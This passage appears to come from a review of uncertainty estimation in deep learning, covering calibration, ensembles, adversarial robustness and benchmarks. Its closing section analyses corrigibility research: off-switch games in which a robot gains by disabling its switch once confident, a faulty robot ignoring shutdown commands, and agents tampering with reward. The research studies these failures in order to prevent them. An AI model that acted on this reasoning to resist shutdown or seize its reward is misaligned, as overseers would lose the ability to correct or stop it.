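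They extend the criticism to Bayesian methods, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. They argue that a Bayesian classifier trained on unlimited photographs of dogs becomes certain of its weights and has no epistemic uncertainty left, even though it could still be shown a cat. They tested this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, trained to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a network with fixed weights.

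The argument is sound when the data completely determine a model's weights, as with the single layer in their experiment, but it does not hold for every Bayesian model. If a Gaussian process assigns zero covariance between cats and dogs, training it on a million dogs leaves its uncertainty about cats unchanged. A large network may also have many weight settings that give the same predictions for every dog but different predictions for cats. The dropout results on gaps between clusters suggest that practical approximations cannot be relied on to preserve those differences.

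The obvious fixes had drawbacks. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of miscellaneous images, improved detection on most tests of new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Adding an "other" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples in it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice.

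On generative models, they reach much the same conclusion as Zhang and Wischik, and give an example in which a worse model of the data detects unfamiliar inputs better. Familiar data come from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and unfamiliar data from $\mathcal{N}(2, 1)$. The correct density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the data badly, but it then rates points as less familiar the further right they lie, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. Among Gaussian mixtures fitted to the features of a large image network, a cruder fit also detected unfamiliar images better.

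Li and colleagues advise people to decide first whether they want a model to cope with a change or to report it. For scans from a new hospital, a correct diagnosis is usually more useful than a warning. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) had already made a case for detection that answers part of this objection. Many detectors work on the output of a finished classifier, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Sometimes the difference itself matters, as when a system has to separate synthetic images from real ones even though it labels both correctly. And some inputs have no correct label, so even a more robust model couldn't give one. Li and colleagues accept this about new classes but question whether a classifier can detect them. Their experiments are hard to dismiss, though they show that detection fails often, not always.

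### Adversarial images

All of these tests use unfamiliar images that were not chosen to defeat the detector. Adversarial images are harder to detect because someone has altered them, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network mislabel them with confidence. Bayesian researchers had some reason for optimism, because if such images lie away from the training data, the networks that fit the data should disagree about them, and epistemic uncertainty should be high.

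John Bradshaw, Alexander Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), at Cambridge, tested this by placing a Gaussian process on top of a deep network and training the two together. The hybrids were much more robust than ordinary networks to the attacks they tried. They also often spread probability over many classes when given adversarial images, indicating uncertainty. However, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2017) tested ten ways of detecting adversarial images, including one based on dropout uncertainty, and found that an attacker who knew about the detectors could evade all ten.

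Smith and Gal (2018) asked which measure of uncertainty should work best for detecting adversarial images. Total entropy is high both for an adversarial image and for a digit so badly written that it could be a 1 or a 7. Mutual information should separate the two, because the adversarial image makes the sampled networks disagree with one another. Their experiments supported this, but when they mapped a simplified space of digit images, they also found some holes, places far from any real digit where dropout was still confident. Combining several dropout networks covered many of these holes, since different networks had them in different places.

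In a related paper of the same year, Gal and Smith proved that a sufficiently idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. The proof requires, among other things, that uncertainty increase away from the training data. They found behaviour close to this in small networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on synthetic digits whose true density they knew. The holes might therefore have come from dropout's crude approximation, and better inference might close them. Ginevra Carbone and colleagues (2020) supported this idea by proving that, in a limit of very large networks and unlimited data, Bayesian networks resist attacks that use the gradient of the prediction.

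Yunzhen Feng, Rudner and colleagues at New York University tested this more directly in *Attacking Bayes* (2024). They attacked Bayesian networks trained with several leading approximations and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on three tasks: predicting the right label, using uncertainty to detect adversarial images, and detecting images from new classes. Relatively simple attacks succeeded on all three. They also traced earlier reports of built-in robustness to conceptual and experimental mistakes. The proofs assume conditions that no real network meets, so these results do not contradict them. But the attacks also succeeded against networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the best available approximation to exact inference, so the approximations made by dropout cannot fully explain the lack of robustness.

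## Calibration and reliability under changed conditions, 2017 to 2024

McAllister and colleagues proposed that a self-driving car compare the expected loss of each action. To do this, the car needs probabilities that match how often its predictions are right. In 2017, Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that most of the networks they tested did not produce such probabilities, even on data similar to their training data.

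### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

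The likely reason is the usual training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making it more confident. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The extra confidence carries over to new images, including the ones the network gets wrong. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its average loss on those images rose. Calibration errors were higher in deeper and wider networks and in networks trained with little weight decay.

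The remedy that worked best was also nearly the simplest. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores $z_k$ by a single number $T$ before the softmax, so the confidence becomes

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

An engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. If the scores for "terrier", "spaniel" and "poodle" are 4, 2 and 1, the ordinary softmax gives "terrier" a probability of 0.84. With $T = 2$, that probability falls to 0.63. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with a matrix of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out data and raised the error to 25.5%.

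With two classes, temperature scaling shrinks the gap between the class scores by the same factor for every input, so it doesn't change how the inputs rank by uncertainty. A hospital can use it to estimate how many of its automated diagnoses will be wrong, but not to improve its choice of which scans to show a doctor. The method also assumes that future data will resemble the held-out data.

The finding about "modern" networks is out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the comparison on newer families of image models and found that the most recent ones, especially those built without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Temperature scaling has lasted better, and research on its basic properties continues in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026).

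### Focal loss

Temperature scaling corrects a network's overconfidence after training. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues at Oxford tried to prevent it from developing. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tracked its loss separately on the test images it classified correctly and incorrectly. Late in training, the average test loss rose, and the misclassified images accounted for all of the rise because the network was growing steadily more confident in its mistakes.

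They replaced the usual loss with focal loss, which other researchers had invented for detecting objects in images:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

The added factor shrinks the loss on examples that the network already gets right with confidence. With $\gamma = 3$, the gradient from an example at $p = 0.2$ is about 1.1 times as large as it would be under the usual loss, while the gradient from an example at $p = 0.9$ is only 0.004 times as large. Training therefore does little to raise $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99. Mukhoti and colleagues also proved that focal loss is an upper bound on a quantity that falls as the entropy of the prediction rises, so minimising it favours less certain predictions. In their preferred version, $\gamma$ is 5 when $p$ is below 0.2 and 3 otherwise.

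| Task | Usual loss | Usual loss, temperature scaled | Focal loss | Focal loss, temperature scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 17.5% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 4.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet images | 15.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | 17.9% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | 7.4% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 1.8% |

The figures are expected calibration errors, and the three image tasks all use the 50-layer network. Focal loss combined with temperature scaling did best in every row, with little change in accuracy. Focal loss alone beat temperature scaling alone only on Tiny-ImageNet, and it made calibration worse on film reviews.

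Focal loss calls for care because, as Mukhoti and colleagues note, its general form is not always lowest at the true probabilities. Suppose that 80% of a certain kind of photograph show terriers and the rest show spaniels. With unlimited data, the usual loss leads a two-class network to assign "terrier" a probability of 0.8, while focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ leads it to assign about 0.59. The method works because the underconfidence it causes roughly cancels the overconfidence from overfitting, but the two may not balance on a new task.

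Mukhoti and colleagues also used the entropy of the softmax to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. With a 110-layer network, the AUROC was 0.62 for the usual loss, 0.60 after temperature scaling and 0.91 for focal loss. With a wider, shallower network, it was 0.97 for the usual loss and 0.98 for focal loss, so the choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

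### Deep ensembles

Guo and colleagues had shown that calibration on familiar data did not require Bayesian inference. A group at DeepMind in London had already argued that estimating epistemic uncertainty did not require it either. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several copies of a network, usually five, on the same data. Each copy started from different random weights and received the examples in a different order. This was enough to make their predictions differ, and training each copy on a random subset of the data made the results worse. Training the networks on adversarial examples as well was optional.

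To predict a class, a deep ensemble averages the probabilities from its members. To predict a number, each member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble combines them:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

If two members predict 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the combined mean is 3 and the combined variance is 2. Half of that variance is the noise each member predicts, and the other half comes from their disagreement.

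Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on the ten regression benchmarks that Gal and Ghahramani had used. The ensembles had a better log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten, sometimes by a wide margin (−1.38 against −1.99 on the energy dataset), but their typical errors were larger on eight. Part of the gain in log-likelihood probably came from the ensembles' learned variance, since the original dropout method assumed the same noise everywhere, so this was not a clean comparison of ensembles with dropout.

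In the tests on unfamiliar data, networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify pictures of letters. Dropout still produced highly confident predictions for some letters, while adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. The ensemble's networks agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a deep ensemble of five networks reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and one of ten networks reduced it to 18.7%.

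Ensembles challenged Bayesian deep learning because they were simpler to use and usually estimated uncertainty as well or better. Researchers could train five networks instead of one, without choosing a prior or approximating a posterior. But this took five times the computation and memory, which is a serious obstacle in a car.

Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are a rival to Bayesian methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call theirs non-Bayesian. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and uses the data to find it, whereas an ensemble combines models that may all be wrong. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate models give heads a probability of 0.2 or 0.7. After many tosses, the posterior puts almost all its weight on 0.7, the less wrong of the two. A plain average of the models gives 0.45, which is much closer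 to the true value of 0.5.

Others treat the ensemble as a rough form of Bayesian inference. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, call theirs "a simple approximation to the posterior". The argument is that the Bayesian predictive integral needs many different weight settings that all fit the data. Five separately trained networks provide these, while a Gaussian around one solution covers only its close neighbours. However, nothing makes training arrive at solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. The Bayesian label would matter most as a recommendation if exact Bayesian inference were known to give the best uncertainty estimates, but by 2020 that was in doubt.

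### Blurred photographs and unknown bacteria

The largest early comparison was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), from Google and DeepMind. It tested most of the popular methods on data that changed step by step. The researchers damaged test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, at five strengths each. The correct labels stayed the same, so the researchers could measure calibration as conditions got worse. The calibration errors over the 80 damaged versions of ImageNet were as follows.

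| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the damage increased, but the ensemble got worse much more slowly than the others. Its size alone does not explain this, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under moderate or heavy damage. Five members were enough for most of the benefit. Dropout was well calibrated, but on ImageNet its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was slightly worse than the ordinary network's.

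Temperature scaling performed much worse in tests by Ovadia and colleagues than in the original tests. They simulated changed conditions on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by randomly replacing some of the information about each one. A temperature chosen on the unaltered data gave a median calibration error of 11.3%, compared with 9.7% without correction. Ensembles scored 10.0% and dropout 8.5%, so ensembles were not the best method on every dataset.

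In the hardest test, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 new classes. Even the best method, again an ensemble, was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

Small benchmarks had been a poor guide to which methods to use. A method that gave each weight its own Gaussian distribution did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) argued that the small regression datasets from the UCI repository, on which much of the field relied, led researchers to favour methods unsuited to large problems. It proposed medical scans as a better test.

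### Which patients to refer to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), Band, Rudner and colleagues at Oxford and Google worked with Gal to extend the earlier benchmark to a full procedure for using uncertainty. The network examines every scan, refers the most uncertain cases to a doctor, and decides the rest alone. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, the network's results on the cases it keeps should improve as it refers more cases.

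Band and colleagues trained networks on 35,126 scans from the United States. In one test, they removed the severe cases from the training data and then showed the networks only severe cases. The networks did fairly well, and their results improved steadily as they referred more cases. Monte Carlo dropout made no errors on the remaining cases after referring about half. An ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same.

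The other test used 2,929 scans from India, with different patients and cameras. The table gives the AUROC for diagnosis, which here is the chance that a scan with sight-threatening disease scores above one without it.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
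| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Independent Gaussians | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |

Before any referral, every network did better on the Indian scans than on the American ones. Essentially all of them passed the British National Health Service's minimum standard, which requires a system to catch 85% of the diseased cases and clear 80% of the healthy ones. A hospital could not have seen from these figures that most methods got worse as they referred more patients. After the ordinary network referred 70% of cases, its scores for the remaining scans hardly separated the diseased from the healthy.

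The results are less dramatic when measured by accuracy, but still not reassuring. At that referral rate, the ordinary network would decide about 879 Indian scans alone and get about 128 of them wrong. Referring 70% of the scans at random would be expected to leave about 121 errors, so the network's referrals would not have improved accuracy on the scans doctors did not see.

Independent Gaussians, the weakest method on American scans, was the only one of the four that still worked on Indian scans. An engineer choosing between methods would normally have had only the American data, and would have rejected this method. Band and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently best under the change of country. This is probably the section's most important result for anyone who hopes to use uncertainty as a safeguard, because the safeguard failed in a realistic setting and the standard measure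 of performance did not reveal the failure.

### Driving by the worst score

Filos and colleagues, from Oxford and Berkeley, tested whether a car could use uncertainty to choose a safer action by itself. Gal and McAllister were among them. Their system learned by imitation. It trained several networks, each of which took in the scene $x$ and estimated how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path $y$. The car then chose the path whose lowest score across the networks was highest:

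$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q(y \mid x;\, \theta_k)$$

Here $q(y \mid x; \theta_k)$ is the likelihood that network $k$ gives to the path. The full rule also adds a term for reaching the destination. Suppose a car that has never met a roundabout is comparing two paths, with these invented scores:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
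| Around the curve | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Networks 1 and 2 both favour driving straight across, as does the average score. The worst-score rule follows the curve because one network rates the straight path as very unlike expert driving. A bad score from a single network can therefore rule out a path, but the rule offers no protection against a mistake that all the networks share.

The researchers trained the system in one simulated town, using the simulator's autopilot as the expert, and tested it on road layouts that town did not have. The table shows how often each version reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

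| Rule for choosing a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Best score in the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

An earlier single-network system had succeeded almost every time on a standard test in a second simulated town, so the new layouts exposed a weakness that the usual benchmark had missed. Taking the ensemble's disagreement into account helped on all three layouts, though even the best rule failed on most roundabouts. The two cautious rules performed similarly, and with 40 to 70 runs per layout, the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

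Disagreement between the networks also helped predict a crash four seconds ahead, though a single network's likelihood score did not. Filos and colleagues then built a version that handed control to the expert when disagreement was high and learned from the expert's actions. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. In the simulator, however, the expert was a program that always responded at once, so the experiment did not address the difficulty that Gal's proposal had faced, that a human driver might not have been watching the road.

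### Cold posteriors

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posterior with a more careful and much slower simulation method, and found that the resulting predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. This challenged a reasonable defence of Bayesian deep learning, that the failures in the tests above were due to the approximations they all used.

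They could improve the predictions by altering the posterior with a temperature. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one that Guo and colleagues applied to a network's outputs:

$$p_T(\omega \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid \omega)\, p(\omega)\big)^{1/T}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the true posterior. A lower value gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the weight settings that already fit best, as if each training example had appeared $1/T$ times. In the earlier example of two weight settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictive probability of "terrier" was 0.78. With $T = 0.5$, the posterior probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the prediction rises to 0.86. As $T$ approaches zero, the first setting's probability approaches 1 and the prediction approaches 0.9.

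On CIFAR-10, accuracy and calibration both improved at temperatures below 0.1, and the benefit persisted down to 0.0001. A network that classified film reviews did best between 0.01 and 0.2. Temperatures below 1 in effect count the data more than once, which Bayesian theory gives no reason to do. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used such cold posteriors without drawing attention to it, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at a temperature of 1. They argued that there is little point in approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts badly. They also observed that, as of early 2020, no company had publicised a Bayesian neural network in industrial use.

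A posterior depends on the assumptions behind it, so the experiment did not refute Bayesian inference. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, blamed the assumptions about noise. People labelled the images in MNIST and CIFAR carefully, so a second label would add almost no information. The usual priors allow for far more label noise than this, and cooling the posterior partly compensates.

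Pavel Izmailov and colleagues gave a different explanation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used enough computation to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest thing to exact inference, on networks of realistic size. Predictions were good at a temperature of 1, and cooling could make them worse. They attributed most of the benefit of cooling reported earlier to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each image and does not fit neatly into Bayes' rule. Deep ensembles also matched the predictions of near-exact inference more closely than standard variational inference did, which supports the Bayesian interpretation of ensembles.

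In the same work, however, near-exact inference did worse than ordinary training on some damaged images. This can happen if, for example, one corner of every training image is black, so that its pixels are always zero. The weights attached to those pixels never affect the training loss. In an ordinary network, weight decay shrinks them to zero, and the network ignores the corner. In Bayesian inference, the data provide no evidence about these weights, so their posterior stays as wide as their prior. If a new camera adds noise to the corner, each sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result to its later layers, where it can drown out the rest of the image.

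The Bayesian network's uncertainty is in a sense justified, since the data did not determine what the corner means, and it could be a useful warning that the camera has changed. But the ordinary network may still label the dog correctly, and a user who wanted that label is worse off with the Bayesian network, even though its inference is more faithful. Making predictions more reliable under this kind of change would require a different prior, because better approximations to the posterior would not help.

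### Reassessment in 2024

By 2024, researchers who still believed in Bayesian deep learning were having to defend it. In a position paper that year, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argued that it was still needed in the age of large-scale AI, but acknowledged that serious obstacles remained.

In November 2024 researchers held a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss what purpose the field still served. The organisers included Ghahramani, by then at Google DeepMind. Fortuin, Khan and colleagues admit in the seminar's report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, that the methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". They blame the difficulty of computing posteriors, the lack of flexible priors and the shortage of suitable benchmarks. They also blame researchers for expecting too much and overlooking simpler tools,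 such as temperature scaling and conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate.

This is a considerable concession from people who had good reason to make the best case for the field. The participants still listed uncertainty estimates among the benefits of Bayesian methods, but accepted that other methods could sometimes provide them too. They thought Bayesian methods were more distinctive in being able to update a model on new data without retraining it from scratch. They therefore wanted new benchmarks that score a system on the quality of the decisions it makes as it learns over time.

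One motion for debate was that Bayesian methods are useless if they cannot scale to large language models. Supporters thought the field would otherwise become irrelevant, while opponents pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data. Laurence Aitchison, of the University of Bristol, argued that the main stage of training a language model does not need Bayesian inference, because the model sees each piece of text only once and overfitting is not a concern. Aitchison thought Bayesian methods fitted more easily into the later stage, when engineers adapt the trained model to a particular task.

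## Uncertainty about rewards and human intentions, 2016 to 2026

The methods described so far measure uncertainty about facts, such as which breed a photograph shows or whether an oncoming car will turn. From 2016, a largely separate group of researchers applied the same mathematics to uncertainty about what objective a system should have. A system that treats its objective as a guess has a reason to take people's objections into account, because they are evidence that the guess was wrong.

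### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people switching it off, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't achieve that objective once it is off. Earlier researchers had tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the machine's reward, but at best they made it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried making the machine uncertain about the reward instead.

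Their game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, who knows the value of $U$. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, but its goal is to do what is best for the human. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, leaving the human to allow it or press the switch. A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth the expected value of $U$ with all the negative outcomes replaced by zero. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

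$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0) \;\ge\; 0$$

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the action being worth 10 and 0.3 to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 7, because the human will block the action if it is bad. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 6. This incentive is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, and zero when it is certain.

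People also make mistakes. The last column below assumes that the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, perfect human | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With this human, the robot does better by disabling its switch once it is more than about 95% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. They did not think that disabling the switch was always a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command in such cases is desirable or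 a flaw. However, a very uncertain robot asks permission so often that it is of little use, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises the balance between too little uncertainty and too much.

The robot's incentive to let people switch it off is therefore likely to weaken as it learns what they want, just as epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly, but people need the off switch most when the robot is confident and wrong.

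### A sign error

Carey (2017) constructed such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's reward function by watching what the person does. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation in Berkeley, funded the paper, and Carey later worked at Oxford.

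In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows. A correctly programmed robot follows the human's advice. But in one case in ten the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about the human's preference and still treats the advice as evidence, but the advice cannot change its choice because both values are higher than 1.

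Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, which is also less than 2 or 54, so the faulty robot ignores the command. The human loses 50 in one case out of twenty, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases together. The human would therefore do better not to use the robot.

Carey then tried hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command whatever it calculated. The human can now ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This stops working if the faulty robot finds a way to avoid situations where the button is available. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it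 brings some small benefit, such as spare parts.

The off-switch theorem is still valid, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. The faulty robot gives a sign error zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Some researchers had proposed a partial check, in which the robot follows human orders for a while and tests whether its model predicts them. Carey replied that a robot checked for only some errors is still incorrigible if it has others. A shutdown button is meant for when every other precaution has failed, but the theorem applies only if the most difficult precaution, giving the robot a correct model of human preferences, has worked. Carey's argument seems decisive on this point, although it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless in a robot whose model is roughly right.

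Researchers have continued to revise the off-switch game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's preferences as messages to the robot and allows for people with limited reasoning ability. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single expected reward cannot satisfy all the usual conditions for corrigibility in a broad class of environments where the agent can tamper with its reward. It proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for resisting shutdown. This approach no longer relies on uncertainty alone to make the agent obedient.

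### Planning for the worst plausible world

Michael Cohen, of Oxford's engineering department and its Future of Humanity Institute, and Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind, dealt with the missing-hypothesis problem by using a very large set of hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose hypotheses are world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. The set can include every model that a computer could run within some limit on time and memory.

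The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, say 95%. Like the driving system of Filos and colleagues, it then judges each plan by its worst score, which here is the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. Because a pessimistic agent tries few new things, Cohen and Hutter also gave it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action when asked. The agent asks when it estimates that the mentor might do much better, or when every plan's worst score is zero.

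Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Here $\mu_E$ is an imaginary world identical to the real one until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero for ever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability. Until $E$ happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so no data can change their relative probability. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will almost certainly keep $\mu_E$ among its models. In that model any plan that brings about $E$ earns no reward, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

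The theorem does not require anyone to define the catastrophe in advance, or even to be able to recognise it. It also covers an agent taking over the device that records its reward, provided no agent has yet done so, which makes it directly relevant to reward hacking. However, it applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid being the first to cure a disease.

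The bound is also useful only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If $\mu_E$ has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period, which would rule out many false models and raise the probability of the true one.

They also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, if a mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails, but heads earns twice as much, the agent learns to favour heads. These results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter did not show how long the agent would take to match its mentor. No one could run the agent on a realistic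 problem, because it would have to calculate a posterior over a vast set of programs and then find the best plan against the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple, and offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### An imitator that asks for help

A system that copies a trusted person needs no reward function, so there is none to get wrong. But a mistake can still take it into situations the person never encountered, where it can make worse mistakes. Existing guarantees for imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as a driving simulator does after a crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removed that assumption.

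Their imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator. It considers any model whose posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

For example, suppose three models give these probabilities for what the demonstrator would do:

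| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The imitator turns left with probability 0.3, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.6. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the true model of the demonstrator always stays among those the imitator uses, where $w$ is the true model's prior probability. When it does, the imitator's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's, and the probability of asking tends to zero. They also proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, such as a crash or a takeover, stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Again, nobody has to specify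 the event.

The guarantees are much weaker in numbers than in words. The sum of the cubes of all the imitator's probabilities of asking is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. With two actions, a prior probability of 0.01 on the truth and $\alpha = 0.0001$, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵. An imitator that asked at every step for five thousand million million steps would satisfy it.

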